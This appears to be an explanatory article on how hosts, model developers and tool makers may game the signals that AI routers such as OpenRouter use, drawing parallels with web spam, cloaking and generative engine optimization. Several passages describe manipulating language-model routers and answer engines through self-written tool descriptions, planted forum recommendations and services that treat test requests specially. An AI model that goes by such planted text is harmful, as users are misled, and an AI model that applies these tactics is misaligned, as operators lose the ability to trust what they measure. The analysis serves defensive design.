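# How competition to be selected by routers and aggregators changes the behavior of AI models

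## What routers and aggregators choose between, and who competes to be chosen

An AI router is software that decides which model, hosting company, tool or agent receives a request. A firm with a customer-service chatbot could send every question to one expensive model, or it could use a router to send the easy questions to a cheap one. An aggregator sells access to many models and hosting companies through one interface, with one account and one bill, and usually routes among them too. The best-known aggregator is OpenRouter, which started in 2023. The payments company Stripe bought it in 2026.

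Any model, host, tool or agent that a router could select is a candidate, and it earns money or influence when selected. The router must choose before it sees the answer, so it relies on what it can measure or read, such as a price, a speed, a test score or a description. A candidate can often improve these without serving the user any better.

### Which model, which host, which tool

Routing a request at an aggregator involves deciding which model answers it and which company's machines run that model. OpenRouter treats these decisions as independent in its guide for programmers. The second decision exists because a model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and more than one company may have a copy. Some developers (the organizations that train models) publish their weights, so any company with suitable machines can become a host and sell the model's output.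 Developers of closed models often license them to a few large hosts, so a request for Anthropic's Claude can go to Anthropic, Google or Amazon. OpenRouter calls all these hosts "providers".

A router often selects a specific endpoint, an address to which software sends requests, rather than just a company. DeepInfra, a hosting company, offers the open model Gemma 4 31B at several endpoints. One stores each of the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 16, and another is a "turbo" version. Using fewer bits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and may change its answers. The same host can therefore process two requests for the same model differently, depending on the endpoint.

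Agents add a third decision, which is what tool to call. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps. Many steps require something from outside, such as a web search, a database lookup, a payment, or another agent that specializes in, say, tax law. The model typically receives a list of tools, each with a name, a short description and a specification of the inputs. It writes a call to the tool that seems to fit, and the surrounding program carries out the call. When the list is long, a search step may first compare the wording of the task with the wording of the descriptions and keep only the closest matches. This can eliminate a tool before the model reads its description.

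Agents, meaning software that acts on its own, already generate most of the traffic through OpenRouter. The company classifies its customers' access keys as human, mixed or agentic. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that agentic keys carried 76% of the company's tokens in October 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text and hosts charge for it.) These percentages measure the volume of text, not the number of tool choices.

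### One request, from arrival to payment

Suppose a programmer has built an app that summarizes legal letters. The programmer buys OpenRouter credits, which can be spent on any model or host. The app then sends a letter to OpenRouter with an account key and the name of a model, which settles the first decision. A programmer with no preference can write "openrouter/auto" instead of a model name. As the guide described this option in mid-2026, software from a company called NotDiamond then picks a model from a pool that OpenRouter has put together, and a model outside the pool can't be picked, however good it is. The programmer can set a dial from 0 (always the most capable model) to 10 (the cheapest), with a default of 7.

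OpenRouter then narrows down the hosts. The programmer may have excluded hosts that store users' text, charge above a certain price, or quantize below some level, and OpenRouter itself drops any host that cannot produce an answer of the requested length. It picks one of the remaining hosts at random, with odds that favor good recent price, speed and reliability. It still sends a small share of requests to hosts that do much worse on these measures, so that it can detect when they improve.

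The host runs the model and sends back the summary. If the host fails, OpenRouter draws again from the model's other hosts. If they all fail, it moves to the next substitute model, if the programmer has listed one. Follow-up messages in the same conversation go to the first host for as long as it keeps the earlier text in its cache, a temporary store that saves it from processing the same text again. A host that wins the first message of a long conversation therefore tends to win the rest too.

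The programmer pays for the run that completes, not for failed attempts. Axios' *What's behind Stripe's OpenRouter move* (2026) explained that OpenRouter earns a percentage fee on top of the model's cost. That cost presumably goes to the host, on whatever terms the two companies have agreed. None of these steps checks whether the summary is good, so a careless summary earns the host as much as a careful one of the same length. Because the price is per token, a longer summary earns more.

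### What candidates gain, and what they can change

Developers compete over the first decision. A developer that sells its own closed model earns something on every token. One that publishes its weights may earn nothing when other companies host them, but it still gains users and a reputation, because OpenRouter ranks models by traffic and the press reports on the ranking. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight* (2026) reported that two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek held first and second place for the fifth week running, and that Chinese developers have had trouble turning their lead in traffic into revenue. Developers compete mainly by changing the weights. Further training is slow and expensive, but it changes the model's answers wherever anyone hosts the new version and can also raise the model's scores on the tests that router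 operators consult. Developers can also choose which test results to advertise, which is quick and cheap.

Hosts compete over the second decision. Their machines cost nearly as much idle as busy, so a host with spare capacity gains from almost any request that brings in more than the electricity costs. Being selected can also bring a host data because, unless the user objects, OpenRouter permits hosts that store users' text and may train on it. Hosts have more ways to compete than developers do. A host that trained the model further would no longer be selling the model it advertises, but it sets the price, the degree of quantization, the number of requests each machine handles at once, the caching, the maximum length of an answer, and when it turns requests away for lack of capacity. It can change most of these quickly, and the user sees only the answer.

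OpenRouter acknowledges in its guide that some hosts serve heavily quantized versions of a model that perform worse than the same model elsewhere. A host is being honest if it discloses that it uses 4-bit numbers and charges less for them, but not if it leaves the quantization undisclosed or practices substitution, which means serving a different or altered model under the name of the one requested. OpenRouter lets users filter hosts by quantization level, but one of the levels it recognizes is "unknown".

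Makers of tools and agents compete over the third decision. Some charge per call or by subscription. Others want the sales that a tool brings in, as an airline does when an agent uses its booking tool. Makers can improve a tool or cut its price, but it is far cheaper to change its self-description, the text about the tool that its maker writes and a router reads. Adding that a tool is "the most reliable source of flight prices" costs nothing, and the language model reads that sentence when it chooses.

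Many companies have several of these roles. Google trains models, runs them, and hosts models from a rival developer, so it is hard to separate its interest in how a router treats hosts from its interest in how the router treats models.

### How much traffic is at stake

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week ending November 22, 2026, or about 30 trillion a day. That was about 29 times the 7.18 trillion that Yicai Global reported for the same week of 2025. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) gave its volume as "10+ trillion tokens per day", from more than 10 million developers and companies.

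One DeepSeek model accounted for 65 trillion of the week's 210 trillion tokens, close to a third. At an illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, one percent of the weekly total, or 2.1 trillion tokens, is worth $420,000 a week. A small change in a routing formula can therefore be worth more to a hosting company than a year's work on its software.

These totals overstate how much OpenRouter's own rules decide, because they include requests in which the user named both the model and the host. They also leave out most of the market, including requests sent straight to a developer, through a cloud platform, or to a company's own machines, and the use of consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

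When Stripe announced in August 2026 that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter, it said OpenRouter offered more than 400 models from more than 80 hosts. Two weeks later, OpenRouter's home page listed more than 500 models. Neither company disclosed the purchase price, but *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cited press reports of $7.5 billion and of more than $8 billion, for a company that investors had valued at $1.3 billion earlier in the year. Stripe announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase (Stripe Japan, *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了*, 2026).

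When Stripe bought OpenRouter, it also gained a position between buyers and sellers of AI models. Forrester's *Stripe Is Acquiring OpenRouter To Control The AI Consumption Layer* stressed the influence this gives Stripe over which hosts and developers receive work, and noted that Stripe already handles payments for companies that sell models. OpenRouter has promised that its routing will continue to serve only the user.

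### Fixed rules, learned routers and language models

How a candidate can win depends on the kind of router. The simplest routers apply a fixed rule that the operator wrote, such as choosing the cheapest host, the fastest, or the one with the best weighted mix of price and speed. OpenRouter chooses among hosts this way, and users can replace its default rule with an ordering by price, throughput (tokens per second) or latency (the wait before an answer begins). OpenRouter measures hosts on recent traffic and reacts to changes within minutes, so a host that speeds up soon gets more requests.

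A learned router uses a trained predictor to guess which model will answer a given request best. Most research deals with a choice between two models, one strong and expensive, the other weak and cheap. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, give the basic rule, which comes from an open-source project called RouteLLM. For a request $q$, the predictor estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, known as the strong model's win rate. The operator picks a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and then

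$$\text{send } q \text{ to} \begin{cases} \text{the strong model} & \text{if } P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) \ge \alpha \\ \text{the weak model} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the threshold $\alpha$ is 0.6, the router sends a request to fix a spelling mistake (predicted win rate 0.1) to the weak model and a complicated question about a contract (predicted win rate 0.8) to the strong one. A higher threshold saves money by sending more requests to the weak model.

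RouteLLM's predictors use different methods to estimate the probability that the strong model wins. One finds past requests similar to the new one and uses people's preferences on those to work out which model tends to win. Another gives each model a score for the request and puts the difference through a logistic function, so equal scores give exactly 0.5. A third, a small classifier based on the language model BERT, estimates the chances of a win, a tie and a loss. A fourth, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, predicts only the weak model's grade on a scale of 1 to 5, and the chance of a grade below 4 is taken as the chance that the strong model wins.

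The resulting numbers have the same name but are on different scales. Zhang and colleagues needed a threshold of about 0.59 with the BERT classifier, and about 0.20 with the Llama predictor, to send half of a sample of exam questions to the strong model. An operator who swaps one predictor for another and keeps the old threshold could send a different share of questions to the strong model and get an unexpected bill.

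All of these predictors use only the request, not the answer the chosen model then gives. They rate each model by its record in past comparisons. A developer that improves its model therefore gains nothing from such a router until the operator collects new comparisons and updates the predictor, and a model that has become worse keeps its high rating until then. Developers can compete, or cheat, by influencing the data from which the operator builds the predictor.

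The remaining kind of router is a language model that reads descriptions of the candidates, as an agent does when it picks a tool. It needs no measurements or track record, so it can choose a tool published the same day. But whoever publishes a tool also writes most of the information the router uses to judge it. One task can pass through all three kinds of router if an agent picks a search tool from its description, a learned router picks the model for the next step, and a fixed rule picks the host.

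### Signals and gaming

A signal is a measured or declared feature that a router uses to choose. Gaming a signal means raising it without raising the value to the user that it is meant to represent.

OpenRouter's default rule for choosing hosts includes an input called "quality", which measures whether the tool calls a host returns are well formed, meaning that a program can parse them and every required field is filled in. In an invented example, a travel app relies on a model to call a flight-search tool with an origin, a destination and a date. Of 100 calls from one host, 95 are complete and correct, and 5 lack the date. The app notices the missing dates and tries those 5 again. The host then installs a filter that fills any empty date field with today's date. All 100 calls are now well formed, so the signal rises from 95 to 100 and the host can expect more traffic. The user still gets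 95 correct searches, but the other 5 are for the wrong day and the app no longer catches them.

If the host had instead repaired the fault that was losing the dates, the signal would have risen by the same 5 points and the user would have benefited. OpenRouter could not tell the filter from the repair by this signal alone. The signal might also have risen without any effort by the host, because the mix of requests became easier that week or because a routine software update improved how dates were handled.

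For that reason, a suspicious number or a gap between two hosts of the same model is weak evidence of gaming. There is little public evidence that any host or developer has deliberately gamed a router, and most claims about how candidates will exploit a particular signal are forecasts based on what they stand to gain and what they can change. Operators still need these forecasts because they have to choose their signals before candidates have had time to respond.

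## What web search shows about forecasting how a ranking will be gamed

Search engines have had to deal with gamed rankings for about thirty years. A high position brings a website visitors and money, and the site's owner can change most of the things an engine measures to decide positions. Changing them to rank higher is called search engine optimization (SEO). Much of it is harmless, such as giving a page an accurate title. *Web Spam Taxonomy* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) reserves the term "web spam" for actions meant to mislead an engine into ranking a page higher than it deserves, which is close to what gaming means for a router.

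When a search engine adopts a ranking signal, site owners find a way to raise it that is easier than improving their sites, and the engine responds. The response usually makes the trick harder without ending it, and often determines the next trick.

### Repeated keywords

The search engines of the 1990s ranked a page largely by matching its words with the words of the query. According to *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019), they considered how often the query's words appeared and gave different weights to the title, the body and the meta tags (labels in a page's code that visitors don't see). Suppose an engine gives 5 points each time a phrase appears in the title, 3 in the meta tags and 1 in the body. A page about cheap flights that has the phrase once in its title and four times in its body scores 9. A casino can score 150 by putting "cheap flights" in its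 meta tags fifty times, without changing what its visitors see.

In 1998, Brin and Page wrote in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google, that search engines' efforts to use metadata had largely failed because people abused any text that visitors could not see. Companies that specialized in manipulating search engines already existed.

Search engines also trained software to recognize pages stuffed with keywords. *Adversarial Web Search* (Castillo and Davison, 2011) outlines the usual method, in which people label a sample of pages as spam or not, engineers turn each page into measurable features, and a program learns which features go with the label. Google's spam policies still list keyword stuffing and white text on a white background, so presumably some site owners still try them.

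### Link farms

Brin and Page wanted a signal that a site's owner could not simply write. They chose links, on the theory that a link from one page to another is a kind of vote. Their formula, PageRank, gives a page $A$ the score

$$PR(A) = (1-d) + d\left(\frac{PR(T_1)}{C(T_1)} + \dots + \frac{PR(T_n)}{C(T_n)}\right)$$

where $T_1$ to $T_n$ are the pages that link to $A$, $C(T)$ is the number of links going out from page $T$, and $d$ is a constant that they usually set to 0.85. Each page therefore passes on 85% of its score, split equally among its links. Each page also receives 0.15 just for existing.

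Link farms exploit that 0.15. Suppose an honest restaurant guide has links from three established pages, each with a score of 1 and five outgoing links. The guide scores 0.15 + 0.85 × 3/5 = 0.66. A spammer owns a shop that nobody links to, and builds a farm of empty pages around it.

| Links | Score of the shop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 10 farm pages → shop | 1.43 |
| 10 farm pages ⇄ shop | 5.14 |
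| 100 farm pages ⇄ shop | 46.49 |

In the second row, each farm page has only its free 0.15 and passes 85% of that to the shop. In the third row, the shop links back to all ten pages, so the score it passes to them returns to it. If $s$ is the shop's score and $f$ is the score of each farm page, then $f = 0.15 + 0.85\,s/10$ and $s = 0.15 + 8.5f$, which gives $s \approx 5.14$. The shop now scores nearly eight times as much as the guide, with no links from anyone else. Adding another ninety pages would cost the spammer almost nothing.

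In 2004, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed a remedy called TrustRank. People inspect a small set of sites, and only the sites they approve receive a starting score. Every other page starts from zero and can gain score only through links that lead, directly or indirectly, from the approved sites. The farm's equations become $f = 0.85\,s/10$ and $s = 8.5f$, and the only solution is $f = s = 0$. Brin and Page had already noticed that restricting the starting score like this could make the system nearly impossible to mislead on purpose.

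It does make a farm useless on its own, but the spammer can still try to buy one link from a trusted page. If that page has a score of 1 and five outgoing links, it passes 0.17 to the shop, and the loop with the farm multiplies this by 3.6, to 0.61. The shop then outranks the honest guide, which no longer gets a free 0.15 and has 0.51 from its three earned links.

People then began buying and selling links. Google now forbids paying for links with money or goods, large-scale link exchanges, and forum comments posted just to carry a link. A site may sell links as advertising if it marks them so that they pass on no ranking credit. Search engines were still better off than before, because a spammer who once needed only empty pages now had to find a seller and risk the engine noticing the sale.

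### Cloaking

Cloaking means showing the search engine a different page from the one visitors get. In one of Google's examples, a site shows the engine a page about travel destinations and shows visitors one about discount drugs. This works because a site can recognize the programs that collect pages for search engines. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web*, citing Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, explains that these programs can be identified by their network address or by the name they send with each request.

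An engine can catch this by fetching the page again, disguised as an ordinary browser, and comparing the two copies. But honest pages also change between visits as their news or advertisements are updated. A fair check therefore fetches at least two copies as the engine and two as a browser, and looks for pages where the engine's copies differ from the browser's by more than the copies within each set differ from each other. Some of these differences are legitimate. Google permits a newspaper to show it a full article and show visitors a paywall, provided that subscribers get the same article.

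Every ranking that depends on inspection has this weakness if the inspected party can recognize the inspector. Better detection of stuffed keywords or farmed links doesn't help, because the page the engine inspects may be good.

### Content farms and rented reputation

Content farms broke none of these rules. They looked up which questions people typed into search engines and paid writers small sums to produce a page for each. The pages were original, visible and on the topic, but many were nearly useless. Google responded in 2011 with Panda, which *The enshittification of online search* (2025) describes as the company's first major publicly announced update. Panda could lower a whole site's ranking because part of the site was poor, so a farm's poor pages could now hurt its other pages.

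When search engines judge pages by their site, a good site's reputation becomes valuable to other people. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes the resulting trade. A payday lender cannot easily build a site that people trust, but it can pay a university or a newspaper to host its page, which then ranks well because of the site it is on. In 2024 the SEO practitioner Scott Moses estimated the fee at $600 to more than $2,000, depending on the site's standing. Site owners can also buy a reputation by registering a domain that a respected organization has let lapse. Google gives the example of casino pages on the former site of an elementary school.

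In March 2024 Google announced policies against both practices and against mass-produced content (Google, 2024). It began enforcing the rule on rented reputation in May, and within a day or so the coupon sections of CNN, USA Today, Fortune and the Los Angeles Times stopped ranking. Forbes and the Wall Street Journal had already blocked theirs from search. In September the product-review section Forbes Advisor began losing visibility too, and the analyst Glenn Gabe counted 1.7 million queries for which it had dropped or disappeared. Google has not confirmed that it penalized the section.

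People made these decisions one site at a time. Google had promised an automated version but held it back, and its search liaison, Danny Sullivan, said the company wanted to be exceedingly careful. The caution is understandable because the rule depends on a site's motive. Google's reviewers look at whether a section matches the rest of the site in design and quality, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. A coupon section that a newspaper runs with a partner will probably pass if the newspaper's editors curate it and take responsibility for it. An unsigned article about CBD oil will probably fail if it is copied from a marketplace that sells the oil and no menu on the site links to it.

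Penalized sites could try moving the content. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving it to another folder of the same site would not solve the problem and might lead to wider penalties. If a site moved it to another established site, the first site would no longer violate the policy, but the second might.

### The European inquiry

Publishers objected that Google was punishing a normal way of making money. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections and product reviews that earn a commission are ordinary sources of revenue for a news organization, and a penalty could remove one from search almost overnight.

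The European Commission opened an inquiry into Google on November 13, 2025, under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. Berry (2025), in *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*, reported that the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, was concerned that Google did not treat publishers in a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory manner". Google called the accusation meritless, and its chief search scientist, Pandu Nayak, said the inquiry risked rewarding bad actors. Google could be fined 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

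Google partly backed down. Under its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), penalties for rented reputation stopped affecting results for searches made from the EU, Iceland, Norway or Liechtenstein on August 30, 2026. Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site there, so that casino pages compete with other casino pages and gain nothing from the newspaper's name. The penalties still apply elsewhere. Sites everywhere can appeal, and eligible ones can then take the dispute to mediation.

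The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesman welcoming the "repeal" of the policy, although Google had kept the policy and changed only its effect in Europe. The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement. Its 12-month target for finishing the case passed in November 2026, and the case still appears to be formally open.

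The full penalty therefore lasted a little over two years in Europe. Its replacement may be better designed, because it removes the borrowed advantage without requiring anyone to prove a motive. A router operator who finds a weak endpoint benefiting from a famous host's record could similarly give that endpoint its own record.

### Mass-produced text, and whether the defenses work

Language models removed most of the cost of running a content farm. Google's rule against "scaled content abuse" covers mass-producing pages mainly to rank, whether a person or a program writes them. Google had released four spam updates in 2026 by early October. The last two were 37 days apart, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, collected reports that the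 August update had mainly caught mass-generated AI text.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well such updates work. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Is Google Getting Worse? A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024), which tracked 7,392 searches for product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo from October 2022 to September 2023. The study also ran a simple search program over a large archive of the web to see what a ranking that nobody was trying to game would return.

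Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, which pay the reviewer a commission on sales, but most of the reviews that the search engines returned did. Pages with more of these links also tended to have simpler text. This shows that the engines favored pages whose authors had a financial reason to optimize them. It doesn't prove that any one page was spam, since a reviewer who earns commissions can be honest.

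Most of the defenders' case comes from the same study, which found that Google's results had improved somewhat by the end of the year. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* quotes its conclusion that ranking updates have a "temporary positive effect", although the engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game". A temporary effect is useful if the engine can repeat it. Nobody can observe what the results would have been without the updates, and keeping quality steady while the price of text falls towards zero would be an achievement.

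A later study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), repeated a large set of Google searches over a period in which Google completed three general updates and two spam updates. For a typical query, only 35.7% of the addresses that Google returned in October 2023 still appeared in March 2024, but the average quality of the sites hardly changed. Averages may conceal improvement on particular kinds of query, but the result suggests that a large change in rankings, including a router's ranking of hosts, does not necessarily serve users better.

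### Optimizing for AI-written answers

Many searches now end in an answer written by a language model that cites a few pages, so site owners compete to be cited or recommended. In 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named this generative engine optimization, or GEO. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) summarizes their finding that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics can affect whether a source appears in the answer. Adding a relevant statistic also helps readers, but rewriting a guess in a confident tone helps only the site owner.

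The methods soon became automatic. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Last Choice*, trace them from fixed writing tips, through programs that search for a string of text to append to a product description, to systems that learn an engine's preferences and rewrite whole pages. They describe what all of these do with one formula. In simplified notation, for a request $q$, a page $x$ and an AI system $M$, the optimizer looks for the version of the page

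$$x_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{x' \in C(x)} V_M(q, x')$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of edited versions that the rules allow, and $V_M(q, x')$ is how visible the optimizer expects version $x'$ to be in the answer. Wen and colleagues point out that benchmarks set $C(x)$ differently. A method that may rewrite an entire page can outscore one that may add a sentence even if it searches less cleverly, so a test of how easily edits sway a system means little unless it states which edits it allowed. On the open web nobody controls $C(x)$. The operator of a router does control it, at least in part, and could for instance cap the length of what candidates write about themselves.

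Optimizers can also now search for effective edits with fewer queries to the real engine. *AgenticGEO* (Yuan and Sun, 2026) trains a small model to predict how the engine will react to an edit, and uses it to discard most ideas before trying them. An optimizer may therefore send too few test queries for a defender to detect it by their volume.

But laboratory results may overstate the danger. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for giving the edited page directly to the language model. In a real system the page must first get through a search and a ranking step, and an edit that works on the model could make the page harder to find. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026), which takes competing pages into account when choosing edits, instructs its rewriting program not to invent quotations, sources or numbers, but anyone who copies the method can delete that instruction.

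Optimizers can influence AI answers without editing their own pages, by planting recommendations on sites such as forums. One analysis cited in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned* found that around 30% of the citations in AI answers to political questions went to user-written content, such as forum posts. Google now counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam, but Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on why this is hard to enforce at the source. A forum is a legitimate site, and a planted recommendation can look just like a sincere one. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) describes a defense in which the model filters its sources before writing an answer. It uses a library of past experience to sort them into those it can use as evidence, those it may use only as a fallback, and those it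 must ignore.

Many companies publish "best of" lists that put their own product first, but this popular tactic may already be losing its value. Lily Ray, a search consultant, examined 100 queries about business software and found that Google's AI answers cited such pages 38% less than before. When an answer did cite one, it left the company out of its recommendations 83% of the time, so a competitor often got the customer. Rijo notes that Ray sells help to sites that Google has penalized, which gives her a stake in the subject. *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google's John Mueller, asked about these lists in an interview, said the company's systems would eventually catch up. Until then, a company can still profit from a list that took an afternoon to write.

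### Five questions to ask about any signal

In his talk *Potential for Adversarial IR*, Davison (2009) urged web spam researchers to predict how spammers would react to the next countermeasure, though he said this was not easy. Researchers have since built formal models of publishers competing for rank, but an operator can get a rough forecast by asking five questions about each signal before using it.

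1. Who controls it? A candidate will exploit text it writes itself before it exploits a signal that depends on other people. If others control the signal, ask whether the candidate can pay them or pretend to be them.
2. What does it cost to move, compared with what a higher position earns? Farm pages cost almost nothing and a place on a trusted site cost $600 or more, so spammers tried farms first.
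3. Does moving it help users? If the cheapest way to raise the signal is to serve people better, competition is welcome. If there is a cheaper way, expect candidates to find it.
4. How soon would gaming show, and to whom? Anyone who reads a page can see stuffed keywords. Cloaking stays hidden until someone checks in disguise.
5. What is the closest precedent in search, and what happened after the engines responded? The second half matters more, because the operator's first countermeasure is usually easy to guess.

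Suppose a router favors models with heavy recent use, on the theory that customers know what works. A developer can raise its model's usage by buying tokens from itself, and if it also hosts the model, it gets most of the money back. At the earlier illustrative price of 20 cents per million tokens, a trillion tokens cost $200,000. If the aggregator's fee is, say, 5%, the developer loses $10,000 plus the expense of running its machines. In return it gains usage equal to about half a percent of OpenRouter's weekly volume in November 2026, with no benefit to users. Payment records would reveal the scheme quickly if one account made all the purchases, but slowly if they were spread across hundreds of accounts.

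In some link farms, the promoted page links back to the farm, so ranking score circulates between them. Money would circulate in the same way if a developer paid to use its own model through a router. The router's operator would probably respond as TrustRank did, by relying on trusted sources, and count only use by established customers. The market in paid links suggests that developers would then offer those customers free credits or discounts to send traffic their way. The operator would find this hard to forbid, since honest developers also give free trials of new models. This is a forecast, and no developer is known to have gamed a router in these ways.

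Other signals have precedents too.

| Signal a router might use | Closest search precedent | First exploit to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Text that a candidate writes about itself | Meta tags and repeated keywords | Wording that fits as many requests as possible |
| Results on test requests | Visits from a search engine's crawler | Better service for requests that look like tests |
| The record of a company's name | Rented site reputation | A weak product under a trusted name |
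| A language model's opinion of an answer | Optimization for AI-written answers | A confident tone and decorative citations |

### Where routers differ from search engines

A search engine sends the visitor to a website and has little data on what happens there. An aggregator passes the model's answer to the user, so it can record failures and repeated attempts, and it could grade a sample of answers if its customers allowed that. It also handles the money, so it can withhold a payment or require a deposit. Google doesn't pay the sites in its ordinary results, so its main penalty is a lower position.

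Routers also have far fewer candidates than search engines do. Google's prototype covered at least 24 million pages in 1998, while OpenRouter has about 80 hosts. A router's operator can sign a contract with each host and test all of them daily. A banned host has to find new machines or a new corporate identity, whereas a banned spammer can register a new web address within minutes. Tools are the exception because anyone can publish one at almost no cost, so a large directory of tools is more like the web of the 1990s than a list of hosts.

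Having few competitors also makes cheating harder to punish. Google could drop CNN's coupons and still have plenty of coupon pages to show. If three hosts serve a model and one of them cheats, removing it eliminates a third of the options and perhaps more than a third of the capacity. The host knows this, which gives it leverage in negotiations.

Search engines have typically taken weeks or months to respond to a new tactic, while OpenRouter adjusts to a host's recent speed within minutes. A host can therefore try a tactic, see how its traffic responds and drop the tactic the same afternoon. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because only the operator of a router can see all of its choices. Gabe, Ray and the academic researchers could study Google because anyone can type a query and see the results.

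## Working out whether a selection rule rewards better service or better appearances

The hardest of the five questions is whether a candidate has an easier way to raise a signal than serving users better. Economists and computer scientists have studied this question for decades, mostly for employees, students and loan applicants. They can answer it exactly in simple cases.

### A host with ten weeks to spend

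Suppose a router scores hosts on their accuracy on a set of test requests and their ratings from customers. A host has ten weeks of an engineer's time to improve its score. The engineer can fix faults in the service, write code that recognizes the test requests and handles them better than other requests, or set up a scheme that gives customers free credits for good ratings.

| Use of one week | Points on tests | Points on ratings |
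|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults | 2 | 2 |
| Recognizing tests | 3 | 0 |
| Rewarding good ratings | 0 | 3 |

The score gives the tests a weight of $w$ and the ratings a weight of $1-w$. Ten weeks of fixing faults add 20 points whatever $w$ is. Ten weeks of recognizing tests add $30w$, and ten weeks of rewarding ratings add $30(1-w)$. At equal weights each trick adds only 15, so the host fixes faults. If the operator raises the tests' weight to 0.8, recognizing tests adds 24, and the host does best by spending all ten weeks on it. Fixing faults is best only while $w$ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

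So a trick can be the fastest way to raise each signal on its own and still lose to honest work, which raises both. But suppose each trick adds 5 points a week instead of 3. The host can then spend five weeks on each trick and gain 25 points on each signal, compared with 20 on each from fixing faults. No choice of weights can make honest work win in that case, and neither can a cleverer formula, such as scoring each host by its weaker signal, because the tricks now raise both signals more than honest work does.

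Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, worked out where the limit lies. Their example is a student who can study, cheat on the exam or copy the homework. In the host's terms, let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the points that a week of honest work adds to the two signals, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ the points that a week of the matching trick adds. Some set of weights makes honest work the best choice exactly when

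$$\frac{h_1}{g_1} + \frac{h_2}{g_2} \ge 1.$$

The left side is the number of weeks of tricks that would replace one week of honest work. It is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33 in the table and 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 when the tricks take less time.

The general version allows any number of activities and signals. Let $\alpha_{ki}$ be the strength with which a unit of effort on activity $k$ raises signal $i$. The least effort that can replace one unit of activity $j$ without lowering any signal is

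$$\kappa_j = \min_{y \ge 0} \sum_k y_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki}\, y_k \ge \alpha_{ji} \text{ for every signal } i.$$

$\kappa_j$ is never more than 1, since an activity can replace itself. If $\kappa_j = 1$, some weighted sum of the signals makes it optimal for the candidate to put all its effort into activity $j$. If $\kappa_j < 1$, the candidate puts no effort into $j$ under any rule that never penalizes higher signals and always rewards raising at least one of them. So if no weights work, more complicated formulas of that kind won't work either.

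The proof assumes that the candidate knows the rule, responds perfectly and has a fixed budget of effort, and that returns to effort never increase. The size of the budget and the rate of diminishing returns affect which weights work, but not whether any weights work. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies candidates who only need to pass a threshold and may not fully understand the rule. This is closer to the situation of a host trying to get onto an approved list.

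The designer must also know how much a given amount of effort raises a signal when a host spends it on tricks and when it spends it on better service. No host will publish the figure for tricks, but an operator can roughly estimate both by giving an engineer one week to raise the signal dishonestly and another to raise it honestly.

If the sum is below 1, the operator can make the tricks harder or add a signal. Suppose the router with the 5-point tricks also starts counting returning customers. Honest work adds 2 points a week to this signal too, and a separate trick adds 5. The sum rises to 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. With equal weights, a week of honest work is now worth 2 points and a week of any one trick is worth 1.67, even though the new signal is as easy to fake as the old ones. This fails if one trick raises several signals at once, so three scores that all come from the same recognizable test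 requests count as one signal.

### When the router measures only part of the job

A router's weights can't reward work that affects none of the signals it measures. Suppose a host divides ten weeks between improving speed, which the router measures, and improving accuracy, which it doesn't, and the value to users is the number of weeks spent on speed multiplied by the number spent on accuracy. If speed earns no extra traffic, the host has no reason to favor either task and may as well spend five weeks on each, for a value of 25. If speed earns even a little extra traffic, the host spends all ten weeks on it, and the value falls to zero.

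Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved a result of this kind in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The worker cares about the total effort but not how it is divided, and will do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The employer gets nothing if the worker puts no effort into the unmeasured task. Under these assumptions, the best linear pay scheme is a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

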